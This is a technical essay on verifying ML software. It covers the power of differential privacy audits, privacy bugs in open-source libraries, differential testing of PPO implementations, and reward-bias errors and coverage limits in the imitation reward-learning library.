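An audit can refute the privacy guarantee with one pair of data sets and one set of outcomes, but the guarantee covers every pair and every set. If the planted digit had revealed no violation, a different image might still have revealed one. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025) write in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* that when an audit finds no violation, users can be assured, at the test's confidence level, that the implementation is private. This claim is too strong, because the confidence level limits only the false alarm rate, and an audit that rarely raises false alarms can still have almost no power to detect a violation.

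A small audit may be unable to refute a false privacy claim. Suppose a program is claimed to satisfy ε = 8 but publishes its training data, so the auditor guesses correctly every time. With 1,000 models on each side, the 99% limits are a TPR of at least 99.47% and an FPR of at most 0.53%, which give a lower bound on ε of only 5.2. Refuting the claim would take about 16,000 models on each side.

Rare leaks are also hard to find. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) discusses an algorithm called Name and Shame, which publishes one randomly chosen record. An auditor who planted one of 60,001 records and ran the algorithm 1,000 times would have a 98% chance of never seeing the planted record. Only a proof that covers the code as well as the algorithm can establish the privacy guarantee.

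### Errors in privacy libraries

Cebere, Erb and colleagues audited 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations (*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, 2026). They argue that most such errors come from how a program uses its noise functions, and that finding them rarely requires statistics.

Their tool, Re:cord-play, runs a program on two data sets that differ by one record. During the first run, it saves the inputs and outputs of every noise function, along with the state of the random number generator. During the second, it restores that state and makes each noise function return its saved output. The inputs to each noise function must not differ between the runs by more than the declared sensitivity, and everything that should not depend on private data must be identical. This check is a kind of metamorphic relation. Both runs use the same random draws, so chance can't cause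 a false alarm. The tool should also detect the error in Backpropagation Clipping, where one example could change the gradient by up to 4,096 times the declared amount.

Several of the violations were simple:

- SmartNoise, in code used for logistic regression, limited extreme values in a copy of the data but then computed its result from the original.
- Diffprivlib calculated one sensitivity from a feature's lower bound and ignored the upper bound, so the sensitivity could come out as zero.
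- Synthcity had a formula for the noise that gave zero under certain settings, which switched off the protection.
- MOSTLY AI's software could use its privacy allowance twice on the same column and report it once.

The violation in Opacus, Meta's library for DP-SGD, depends on the definition of neighbouring data sets. Opacus scaled its updates using the exact number of training examples. That number is private if neighbouring data sets differ by an added or removed record, but it can be public if they differ by a replaced record, since replacement leaves it unchanged. Cebere and colleagues consider the leak a problem mainly for small data sets.

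The researchers also tested parts of five other libraries, including OpenDP, JAX Privacy and TensorFlow Privacy, and the tool found no violations. This result covers only the data sets and code paths they tried. They also stopped at the first error in each implementation, so the 13 violations are not a full count. The basic check relies on the noise functions being correct. For unvetted functions, a second version of the tool runs each one many times on its saved inputs and estimates its ε, which takes much less computation than rerunning the whole program.

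### Audits from a single training run

Training thousands of models is practical for small digit classifiers but not for large networks. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) train only one model. They flip a coin for each of many examples to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, they score each example by how strongly the model seems to have learned from it. They guess that the examples with the highest scores were included and those with the lowest were not, and they may make no guess about the rest.

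If δ is 0, differential privacy limits the chance that any guess is right to e^ε/(e^ε + 1). Steinke and colleagues prove that the total number of correct guesses is no more likely to exceed any given number than if each guess were independently right with that probability. For a claimed ε of 0.21, 1,000 such independent guesses would average about 552 correct, with a standard deviation of about 16, so an auditor who got 620 right could reject the claim.

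The test of the method used an image classifier with 5,000 planted examples. The auditor could insert arbitrary gradients and see the model after every step. At ε = 8, the planted examples reduced accuracy from 78% to 76%.

| ε from the proof | Highest expected share of correct guesses | Lower bound from one run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.7 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 1.8 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 3.5 |

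The bounds are well below the values from the proof, so substantial errors can pass. If a program claimed ε = 4 but had only enough noise for ε = 8, the audit would return about 3.5, which is below 4, and the error would go undetected. A program that claimed 1 and delivered 2 would fail, because the audit would return about 1.2. Annamalai and colleagues report that the best later single-run method reached only about 4.5 for a theoretical ε of 8, even with an equally powerful auditor.

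Planting more examples can't always close this gap. Keinan and colleagues prove that an audit with many runs approaches the true ε if it uses the right data sets, but that an audit with one run may not, for three reasons. The algorithm may expose only a few records, as Name and Shame does, it may leak only on rare runs, or the effects of the planted examples may interfere with each other. For example, suppose a program publishes only whether the number of included examples is odd or even. Someone who knows whether each example but one was included can work out the last one with certainty, so the program provides no privacy. But an auditor who has to guess all of them from that one fact does no better than chance.

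Interference is a particular problem for DP-SGD because the algorithm adds gradients together. Keinan and colleagues reduce interference by telling the auditor the right answer after each guess, which helps with later guesses. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) focuses instead on the design of the planted examples. *UniAud* (2025) notes that methods that use a single training run lose power, especially when they plant many examples.

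*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) proposes an audit for models that are already trained and released. The audit compares the model's behavior on examples from its training data with its behavior on other examples. Because the examples were not assigned to the two groups at random, the groups may differ in other ways. For example, if the training examples are older, an auditor may be able to tell the groups apart even if the model leaks nothing. The method corrects its estimate for such differences, so its result depends on that correction, whereas the earlier audits can rely on random assignment.

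## Five implementations of the PPO algorithm compared

Most reinforcement learning algorithms have no guarantee that an audit could refute, and no formula gives the distribution of their scores. But several software libraries implement the popular ones, so a tester can check whether their results disagree. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues applied this method, called differential testing, to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025). OpenAI researchers had published PPO in 2017. The team tested five libraries on 56 Atari video games, training an agent five times for each combination of library and game. These 1,400 runs, together with reruns and smaller experiments, took about 10,000 hours of graphics processor time.

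Researchers often treat such libraries as interchangeable. Hundal and colleagues found 23 papers that used a version other than the original or mixed two versions of the same algorithm. They had also compared five versions of DQN, an older algorithm, on three games and found large differences. For example, in Stable-Baselines3 the agent starts taking fewer random actions as soon as training begins, while in Google's library Dopamine this starts much later.

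### How PPO works

The basic gradient estimate, R · ∇ log π(a), is unbiased only for actions that the current policy chose, so a program that relies on it has to discard its data after every update. PPO uses each batch several times and limits how far the policy has reason to move. Let r be an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. Let A, the advantage, be how much better the action turned out than a second network, the value network, had predicted. PPO maximises the average of

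min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where clip replaces r with the nearest limit if it lies outside the range. Suppose ε is 0.1 and an action with a probability of 20% turned out well. The objective rises as the action becomes more likely, but only until its probability reaches 22%.

A working program requires many choices that this formula leaves out. *Possible inconsistencies with the PPO implementation* (hexonfox, 2024), a bug report on the same experiment, lists about 40 settings. For example, the agent plays eight copies of a game for 128 steps each, learns from these 1,024 steps in four passes, and repeats this until it has played 10 million steps.

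### Comparing distributions of scores

Because runs of the same library also differ, Hundal and colleagues compared distributions of scores. They averaged each agent's reward over its last 100 games and rescaled it so that 0 means random play, 1 means the level of a professional human tester, and anything above 1 counts as superhuman.

The study measured uncertainty with a stratified bootstrap. For each game, a program draws five runs at random, with replacement, from the five available, so some runs can appear more than once and others not at all. It then computes the statistic over all games, repeats the process many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. "Stratified" means that the program draws separately within each game, so every game keeps its weight.

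Hundal and colleagues also calculated the probability of improvement, which is the chance that a run of library X beats a run of library Y on a randomly chosen game. Each library has five runs per game, so each game provides 25 pairs, and a tie counts as half a win. They called X better if the 95% interval lay above 0.5 and its upper end exceeded 0.75.

Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL and OpenAI's Baselines were superhuman in half of their runs, while RLlib and Tianshou were superhuman in less than 15%. By the criterion above, each of the first three was better than both RLlib and Tianshou, and none of the three was better than another. However, an average over 56 games can hide large differences in a few. If one library lost every comparison on four games and tied on the other 52, its probability of improvement would still be 0.46.

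### The two libraries that fell behind

| Game | RLlib | Tianshou | Stable-Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −19.9 | 20.8 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 20.5 |
| Ice Hockey | −6.3 | −4.3 | −4.0 | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| Breakout | 1.9 | 20.4 | 418.4 | 410.6 | 407.2 |
| Asteroids | 1,239 | 8.2 | 1,637 | 1,476 | 1,520 |

Tianshou matched the best libraries at Pong and Ice Hockey but scored far lower than RLlib at Asteroids, although RLlib's agents had barely learned to play. Tianshou's developers traced the discrepancies to a misleading code example in their repository. Hundal and colleagues don't say what was wrong with the example, but the scores suggest that the program measured the agents incorrectly. During training, Atari programs usually replace every reward with −1, 0 or 1 and treat the loss of a life as the end of the game. Neither change affects Pong, where each point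 is already worth 1 and there are no lives.

In Breakout, a brick is worth 1, 4 or 7 points, with an average of 4, and the player has five lives. An agent that scores 410 points has broken about 100 bricks, or 20 per life. Tianshou's recorded score of 20.4 would match this if it counted bricks per life instead of points per game. In that case, Tianshou's agents may have played as well as the others.

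RLlib's failure may come from a setting whose meaning differs between libraries. The forum post *Unable to replicate original PPO performance* uses the same settings as the study and reports nearly the same scores. It sets RLlib's vf_clip_param to 0.1 to match value clipping. In its usual form, described in OpenDILab's *value clip*, value clipping limits how far the value network's prediction can usefully move from its old value. According to a reply in the forum thread *Ray RLLIB PPO does not solve very simple problem*, vf_clip_param instead caps the value network's loss.

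Suppose the network predicted 2.00 before the update and predicts 2.05 now, while the target is 3. In the usual version, the prediction has moved by less than 0.1, so the loss is 0.95², or 0.90, and its gradient pushes the prediction up. RLlib caps the loss itself at 0.1, which makes the gradient zero, so the network learns nothing from this example. It would learn only from predictions within about 0.32 of their targets.

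Confirming that this is the cause would require a rerun with a higher cap. An earlier forum report, *PPO results do not match StableBaselines3 results with same settings*, describes an RLlib run without the cap that still averaged below 100 on the game Alien, where Stable-Baselines3 exceeded 1,000. But the RLlib program clipped the rewards before recording them, so the two scores are not comparable. Hundal and colleagues concede that they may have configured RLlib incorrectly. The widest gaps in their study may therefore come from an example script and a mismatched setting rather than from errors in either library's PPO code.

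### Nine games with different scores

Hundal and colleagues looked for causes only among the three better libraries, where they expected subtle differences rather than critical bugs. For each game, they ran an analysis of variance, which tests whether the libraries' averages differ by more than variation between runs of the same library would explain. The p-value was below 0.05 in nine games.

| Game | Stable-Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines | Baselines with the standard time limit | p before | p after |
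|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.092 |
| Chopper Command | 5,519 | 6,057 | 841 | 914 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Double Dunk | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −3.0 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.107 |
| Gopher | 1,521 | 4,946 | 4,752 | 5,086 | 0.0047 | 0.0057 |
| Krull | 10,370 | 9,589 | 9,536 | 9,654 | 0.0003 | 0.036 |
| Robotank | 19.8 | 9.5 | 13.9 | 12.7 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
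| Tennis | −4.2 | −4.2 | −14.2 | −3.9 | 0.0092 | 0.996 |
| Video Pinball | 37,963 | 55,678 | 48,812 | 72,581 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Zaxxon | 10,241 | 5,548 | 6,025 | 6,686 | 0.014 | 0.0082 |

Reading the three programs side by side revealed three differences. The first was the maximum length of a game. Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL stopped each game after 108,000 frames, which is 30 minutes of play, while Baselines relied on an older package that allowed longer games. When Hundal and colleagues gave Baselines the same limit, the differences in Atlantis, Double Dunk and Tennis were no longer significant. Longer games change what the agent learns from, and they can also change its score without any change in skill, since an agent in Atlantis collects more points by playing for longer. The error was in Baselines, the original implementation, which a tester would naturally have taken as the reference.

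The second difference was in gradient clipping, which limited the gradient's length to 0.5. Baselines uses a TensorFlow function for this, and the other two libraries use a PyTorch one. Hundal and colleagues switched clipping off in all three libraries and retrained the agents, but the differences in scores remained. The two functions use the same formula, except that PyTorch adds 0.000001 to the gradient's length before dividing. Giving both functions the same gradient would have shown how little this matters, without any retraining. The third difference was that Baselines averages gradients over several parallel processes. Switching this off made no difference to the results either.

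### How many of the differences are real

If the implementations were identical, 56 tests at the 0.05 level would produce about three rejections on average. Nine or more would occur only about 0.2% of the time if the tests were also independent, so the implementations almost certainly differ somewhere. But the count doesn't show which of the nine differences are real.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less. Here the new level is 0.05/56, or 0.0009. Before the time limit was corrected, four of the nine retested games had p-values below this level: Atlantis, Chopper Command, Double Dunk and Krull. Afterwards, only Chopper Command did. Counting only the nine retested games would give a less strict level of 0.0056, and Gopher's p-value is slightly above that.

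When hexonfox reported the six remaining differences to CleanRL's developers, one reader asked whether random seeds could explain them. hexonfox replied that seeds would probably have affected more than six games, since the other 50 also had random seeds. This argument is weak, because random variation is expected to produce significant differences in only a few games. If Chopper Command is excluded, five or more rejections in 55 tests would occur by chance about 14% of the time.

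The pattern of the scores is better evidence that a real difference remains. In each of the five weaker cases, CleanRL and the corrected Baselines are closer to each other than either is to Stable-Baselines3, although only just in Video Pinball. If the three programs were equivalent, the same library would be the odd one out in all five games in only about one of every 81 studies. This evidence calls for some caution because the pattern was noticed only after the results were in.

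The developers of Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL suggested two possible causes, value clipping and the handling of time limits. When a time limit stops a game, the agent could still have earned more reward. Baselines and CleanRL treat this ending like any other and count the future reward as zero, while Stable-Baselines3 adds the value network's estimate of it. This would make Stable-Baselines3 differ from the others, but only in games that last long enough to reach the limit. The developer who pointed it out was unsure how much it matters on Atari.

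The libraries may also differ in games where the test found no significant difference. With five runs per library, the corrected test would miss a gap of two standard deviations between one library and the other two about four times in five. In Kangaroo, Stable-Baselines3 averaged 8,087 and the others 4,623 and 4,368, yet the p-value was 0.37 because the scores varied so much between runs. Using more runs per game and more games would help detect such differences. The Atari-5 benchmark project proposes smaller selections of these games, but according to Hundal and colleagues, any of them would have missed at least six of the nine differences.

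### Changing the library in a published study

Hundal and colleagues repeated part of a 2017 study by Islam, Henderson and colleagues to find out whether the choice of library can change a study's conclusions. The 2017 study, which more than 300 papers have cited, recommended settings for DDPG and tested them on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. DDPG is an algorithm for continuous actions, such as the forces in a robot's joints. Hundal and colleagues used the DDPG version in Stable-Baselines3 and trained five agents per setting.

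| Setting | Finding in 2017 | Finding with Stable-Baselines3 |
|---|---|---|
| Network size | Layers of 400 and 300 units are best | Layers of 100 and 100 units do as well |
| Reward scale | Leaving rewards unscaled is best | No clear difference between the three scales |
| Batch size | 128 is best | 128 is best |

They conclude that switching libraries was enough to change two of the three outcomes. But they compared their new runs with the published results and did not rerun the earlier code, so chance or a newer simulator could also explain the change. Islam and colleagues had themselves found that two groups of runs from the same experiment can look very different. In both changed cases, a clear winner became a tie, and with only five runs, a real but moderate advantage would often look like a tie.

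Janssens (2025), in *How Stable are Baselines*, tested the same concern more directly by comparing PPO and two other algorithms in Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL and TorchRL. Scores sometimes differed significantly between libraries under the same settings. The ranking of the algorithms mostly stayed the same under those settings, but not with each library's default settings. A researcher who only wants to know which algorithm is better may therefore be fairly safe using any of these libraries, provided the settings match. Janssens used five runs per condition and fewer environments than Hundal and colleagues, but considers their analysis of the code too shallow.

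### Agreement between related programs

A disagreement shows that at least two programs compute different things, but not which one is wrong. Taking a majority vote is risky. CleanRL and Baselines share the flaw in handling time limits, and the library that corrected it is in the minority. A tester who compared only CleanRL with Baselines would have missed the problem.

The three better libraries are related, so they are likely to share errors. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) explains that the developers of Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL built their versions to closely match ppo2, a PPO program in OpenAI's Baselines. The comments in Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo* also credit code borrowed from other PPO programs. Agreement among three programs written independently from the published paper would be much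 stronger evidence of correctness.

Hundal and colleagues recommend that developers compare their libraries automatically as part of their builds. Repeating the full study after each code change would take far too much computation, but comparing individual functions takes little and locates the fault. Their objection to function comparisons is that libraries divide the work differently, so only some functions have a counterpart elsewhere. The loss function usually has one. If a tester gave RLlib and Stable-Baselines3 the same stored batch and weights, their different treatments of value clipping would produce different losses before any training.

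Tianshou's developers replied that they already had plans for automated comparisons. Tianshou's *Releases* page lists a package for repeating an experiment with many seeds, and version 1.2.0 added determinism tests to confirm that a rewrite of the code leaves training unchanged. These tests can detect new errors but would not catch any that the old code already had. The developers of Baselines and RLlib had not responded to the reports about PPO when Hundal and colleagues wrote.

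### Details missing from the published algorithm

PPO has at least two possible specifications, the 2017 paper and OpenAI's code. According to the Stable-Baselines3 documentation, its version includes changes that OpenAI never documented, such as rescaling the advantages and clipping the value function. These changes are deviations if the paper is the specification, but if the code is, a program that omits them is wrong.

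The PPO paper's scores can be quite different from those of today's libraries. The ICLR Blog Track lists the paper's score on Breakout as 274.8, whereas Baselines averaged 407.2 in the runs by Hundal and colleagues. Someone who reproduced the paper's score exactly might compare it with the libraries' scores and conclude that their code was broken.

*Implementation Matters in Deep RL* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared PPO with TRPO, an earlier algorithm, while adding or removing details of the code, such as scaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate during training. Most of PPO's advantage over TRPO came from these details, and relatively little from the clipped formula that defines the algorithm. A program that implemented the formula perfectly but omitted the details would perform much worse than the published method, and a tester might search the formula for a bug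 that isn't there.

The same problem arose when researchers applied PPO to language models. In 2020, OpenAI used it to train models to summarise online posts according to human preferences. In 2024, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt that work from scratch and listed more than 20 implementation details they considered important. Their larger models wrote better summaries than a smaller model OpenAI had released. This shows that the new program worked well, but not that it computes the same thing as OpenAI's, because a larger model could make up for a considerable error in the training code.

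## A reward learning library with 98% test coverage

The PPO libraries that Hundal and colleagues compared train an agent on a reward that somebody has already written as a formula. For many tasks nobody can write that formula, so reward learning programs infer the reward from expert demonstrations or from people's comparisons. Errors can therefore go unnoticed in how the program learns the reward, as well as in how it trains an agent to pursue it.

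In *imitation*, Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) describe an open-source library of seven such algorithms. Researchers use it as a baseline for new methods, so an error that weakened it would make a new method look better than it is. The developers therefore took more care than most. Their tests run 98% of the code, they check it with two type checkers, and they benchmarked the algorithms on five simulated robots with five seeds each.

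| Algorithm | Learns from | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Recorded expert actions | Policy |
| DAgger | Expert advice during training | Policy |
| GAIL | Demonstrations | Policy |
| AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) | Demonstrations | Reward and policy |
| Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstrations, in small tasks | Reward and policy |
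| Density estimation | Demonstrations | Reward and policy |
| Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences | Comparisons of short clips | Reward and policy |

GAIL and AIRL both train a discriminator, a network that takes a situation and an action and estimates the probability D that they came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent earns more reward the more its actions look like the expert's. As the agent improves, the discriminator has to find subtler differences.

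### What the checks can establish

A type checker confirms, without running the code, that each function receives the right type of value, but it doesn't check what the numbers mean. One function in imitation has a parameter called labels_expert_is_one, but its description gives 0 as the label for the expert and 1 for the agent. The labels are an array of integers under either convention, so a type checker would accept both. According to the library's release notes, the developers also corrected the same function because it treated logits as probabilities. A type checker would miss this error too, because a probability D and its logit, log(D/(1 − D)), are both decimal numbers.

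For unit tests, imitation includes generators of random episodes for property-based testing and a statistical check that training has improved the agent. The check applies a permutation test to the total rewards of some episodes from before training and some from after. In one example from the source code, the old episodes score 5, 6, 7, 4 and 4, and the new ones score 7, 5, 9, 9 and 12. If training had changed nothing, any split of the ten scores into two groups of five would be equally likely. The old episodes average 5.2, and the first group averages that or less in 7 of the 252 possible splits. This gives a p-value of 2.8%, below the default limit of 5%, so the check passes.

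The 5% threshold limits how often code that learns nothing can pass. The false alarm rate depends instead on how much correct code improves and how many episodes the tester runs. One tutorial for the imitation library sets the threshold at 0.1%. A test with five episodes per group could never meet it, because its lowest possible p-value is 1/252, or about 0.4%.

A pass means only that the agent scores higher than before. An agent that scores far below the expert can pass, and the check doesn't evaluate the learned reward. Requiring expert performance in every build would be slow. The example in imitation's *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)* trains for 20,000 steps, and matching the expert takes 2,000,000.

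### An unexplained score on Ant

The benchmarks do compare the agents with the expert. Ant is a simulated four-legged robot that has to run.

| | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Swimmer | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −356 | −272 | −60 | 1 | −22 |
| AIRL | −110 | 3,444 | 2,675 | 276 | 722 |
| GAIL | 2,126 | 3,010 | 2,671 | 294 | 2,643 |
| Expert | 2,408 | 3,465 | 2,631 | 298 | 2,673 |

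On Ant, AIRL covered only 9% of the distance from random actions to the expert. The original AIRL paper reported a good result, which Wizwand's leaderboard *Imitation Learning on Ant* lists as 1,239 for AIRL and 1,538 for the expert. Gleave and colleagues point out that the paper used a custom version of Ant, while they used the standard one. They did not test whether this explains the gap, so the code, the algorithm or the environment could be responsible. GAIL shares most of its training code with AIRL and did well on Ant, so an error in the shared code could explain AIRL's poor result only if it harmed AIRL much more than GAIL.

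There was at least one known difference between the library and the published algorithm. In the AIRL paper, each round collects new episodes, trains the discriminator on them and then updates the policy with the resulting reward. The library updated the policy first, using the previous round's discriminator. A developer, taufeeque9, proposed switching to the paper's order and reported each agent's score as a fraction of the expert's:

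| AIRL | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Swimmer | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library's order | 0.259 | 0.447 | 1.008 | 0.663 | 0.176 |
| Paper's order | −0.04 | 0.993 | 1.01 | 0.926 | 0.270 |

Following the paper more than doubled the score on HalfCheetah but lowered it on Ant. Some of this may come from taufeeque9 tuning the settings separately for each environment. The second row, unlike the first, also matches the 2022 benchmark to within about 0.01 (for example, 3,444 / 3,465 = 0.994). The published scores therefore seem to come from the reordered code, although imitation's documentation still describes the other order. Anyone who installed the library may have run a different algorithm from the one in the benchmark.

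AIRL's reward differs too. The discriminator computes D = e^r/(e^r + π(a)), where r is the output of the reward network and π(a) is the probability that the policy gives to the action. It follows that

log D − log(1 − D) = r − log π(a)

The left-hand side is the usual statement of AIRL's reward, but the source code of imitation trains the policy on r alone. The missing term would add 2.3 to the reward for an action with a probability of 10% and only 0.1 for one with 90%, so it encourages the policy to vary its actions. The developers may have left it out because some reinforcement learning algorithms already add a similar bonus, but they give no reason in the source code.

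In the later results of imitation's *Benchmark Summary*, AIRL averages 2,486 on Ant over ten runs, or 98% of the way from random actions to the expert. It reaches only 63% on HalfCheetah and 46% on Walker. The library can therefore learn Ant, but the developers had changed the settings and the version of the environments. The new scores are not comparable with the old ones, since an expert-level score on Hopper is now about 200 instead of 2,600. Finding the cause of the −110 score would mean changing one factor at a time. A good first step would be to use the library's debugging option that trains the policy on the true reward. If the agent still failed on Ant, the reward network could not be the cause.

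### Zero reward after the end

Many implementations of GAIL and AIRL have a different error, but it can't explain the score on Ant because it requires episodes of varying length. A Hopper episode, for example, normally ends when the robot falls over. Most programs treat the reward after that point as zero, often without an explicit line of code. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues showed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) that this zero makes the agent prefer long or short episodes regardless of what the demonstrations contain.

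The simplest case is a discriminator that knows nothing and always answers 0.5. Agents discount future rewards, and with the common discount of 0.99 a reward of r per step over T steps is worth

r × (1 − 0.99^T)/(1 − 0.99)

GAIL programs commonly compute the reward as either −log(1 − D), which is never negative, or log D, which is never positive.

| Reward formula | Reward per step at D = 0.5 | Total over 50 steps | Total over 1,000 steps |
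|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.69 | 27 | 69 |
| log D | −0.69 | −27 | −69 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent learns to stay alive with the first formula and to end the episode as soon as it can with the second. AIRL's formula, in the last row, gives zero reward when D is 0.5. But a discriminator can easily recognise an untrained agent. If D is 0.1, the reward is −2.2 per step, so the agent may learn to end its episodes early before it learns to imitate.

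Training the discriminator better doesn't remove the problem. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Suppose the agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and only then to the goal. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of both records, so an ideal discriminator gives it D = 1/2. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's record and a quarter of the agent's, so D = 2/3. The expert never moves back, which earns nothing. Under −log(1 − D) and a discount of 0.99, the totals are

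- expert's route: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78
- route with the detour: 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 = 2.44

The agent gets more reward by wasting time. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) generalises this to a perfect discriminator that gives a fixed reward for each expert action and nothing for any other. Looping forever then gives a higher return than finishing the task whenever the discount factor is above 0.618, and values used in practice are close to 1.

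#### Learning a reward for the end

Kostrikov and colleagues corrected the bias by adding an extra state that the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves. They also added it to the demonstrations, so the discriminator can learn whether the expert tends to end up there, and the state's reward need not be zero. If the discriminator still outputs 0.5 everywhere, a 50-step episode now has a return of 27 from its steps and 42 from the time after it ends, for a total of 69, the same as a 1,000-step episode.

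The correction assumes that all endings are much alike. Jena and colleagues tested a task in which the agent must open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red door is still closed. The extra state looks the same after success and failure, so an agent can collect its reward by going straight to the blue door. In their tasks with several possible endings, the corrected method settled on poor policies.

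### A third of expert performance with no demonstrations

The bias can look like learning. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper with the reward −log(1 − D) and fixed the discriminator's output D at 0.5, so the agent saw no demonstrations and earned the same positive reward at every step. It still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning achieved with demonstrations. The constant reward favoured staying upright, which is most of the task on Hopper, so a test that checks whether training improved the agent would pass.

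*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tiny tasks designed to expose the bias. The agent can move back and forth between two states for up to 10 steps or leave for a third state, which ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so the best policy is to stay in the first task and leave in the second. The tests use 15 seeds. This library's GAIL matched the expert in the first task and did worse than random actions in the second. The version by the lead author of the AIRL paper had the opposite bias, succeeding in the second task and failing in the first. On a realistic benchmark, one of these programs would look better than the other for reasons unconnected with imitation.

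*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* by Wang (2021) contains the same pattern on a larger scale. Wang trained GAIL with eight reward formulas and rescaled the scores so that the expert scores about 1.

| Reward formula | Sign | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | Positive | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| D | Positive | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.08 |
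| e^D | Positive | 1.11 | −0.01 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| log D | Negative | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | Either | 1.11 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Every formula works in HalfCheetah, where episodes never end early. In the other three environments, a fall ends the episode, and the formulas that can give negative rewards fail completely. Positive rewards aren't sufficient, though. Under e^D, even the least convincing action gets a reward of at least 1, and Wang suspects that this obscures the discriminator's signal early in training. Wang concludes that −log(1 − D) is a good choice for typical control tasks. The table supports that for tasks where survival is the aim, but it provides little evidence of how well the formula conveys the demonstrations.

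*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) automates the choice by using a language model to propose reward formulas and keeping those that produce the best policies. Such a search could also select a formula because it suits the way the tasks end, unless all episodes have the same length.

#### Why the library refuses unequal episodes

By default, the imitation library stops with an error if GAIL, AIRL or the preference algorithm receives episodes of different lengths. Fixing the length removes the bias because adding a constant to every step's reward then changes every policy's total by the same amount. For the benchmarks, the developers changed Ant, Hopper and Walker so that each episode continues to the time limit even if the robot falls.

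The developers could have adopted the correction by Kostrikov and colleagues instead, but they object that an episode's ending also leaks information about the true reward. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole and the episode ends when it falls, the agent needs to learn only whether the reward is positive or negative, which is one bit. The correction lets every algorithm exploit this leak equally, so a high score still wouldn't show that an algorithm can learn a complicated reward. Users can switch the refusal off. Among the legitimate reasons for doing so, the documentation lists a unit test to check that the algorithms still run on such tasks, but such a test would pass with the bias present.

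### A coding error or a flawed specification

Freire and colleagues write that many implementations "incorrectly" give the end of an episode a value of zero, which suggests a coding error. GAIL's theory supports them. The algorithm is supposed to make the agent visit each state and take each action as often as the expert does, counted as a sum of discounted visits over unlimited time, including the time after an episode ends. A program that leaves this time out matches a different quantity from the one in the theory.

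However, the code follows the published instructions. The comments in imitation derive −log(1 − D) from a specific line of the GAIL paper's pseudocode, accounting for the paper's use of D as the probability that an action came from the agent. Ordinary reinforcement learning also defines the reward after an episode ends as zero. This is harmless when a designer has chosen the other rewards with that zero in mind, but not when a network learns them and nothing fixes their level. On this reading, the programmer correctly implemented a faulty specification.

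If the pseudocode is the specification, the second reading is the right one, and comparing the code with the pseudocode line by line would find nothing. Only a test of whether the algorithm achieves its purpose, such as the two tasks with +1 and −1, would reveal a problem. But such a test can't show whether the mistake is in the code or the algorithm. Another of Freire and colleagues' tasks has a safe route to a reward of 1 and a shortcut with a 50% chance of −100. An older algorithm, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, does badly on this task even when implemented correctly, because its formulas assume the agent controls chance outcomes. Its successor, maximum *causal* entropy, does well.

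### What coverage measures

Any test that trains GAIL runs the line that computes −log(1 − D), so a coverage tool counts that line as covered whether or not the reward is suitable. The bias arises because the code has no line that rewards the time after an episode ends, and a coverage tool can't count a missing line as untested.

In an August 2023 version of the proposal to reorder training, *Adversarial algorithm matching original paper's implementation*, taufeeque9 had to recalculate the rewards and advantages after each discriminator update. Some of the necessary values were no longer in memory, so the new code reconstructs them from the old ones. The tests for these algorithms all passed and covered 98.68% of the changed lines, but taufeeque9 noted that nobody had written a test of whether the reconstructed values were correct.

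The percentage also depends on which files are counted. By then the library's coverage was 96.33%, or 8,467 of 8,789 lines, including test files. Counting test files raises the average because nearly all their lines run during testing. Examples and scripts can lower it, since imitation's *Ways to contribute* exempts them from any coverage requirement. Contributors must not let the overall figure fall, but they can meet this rule with a test that runs new code without checking its output.

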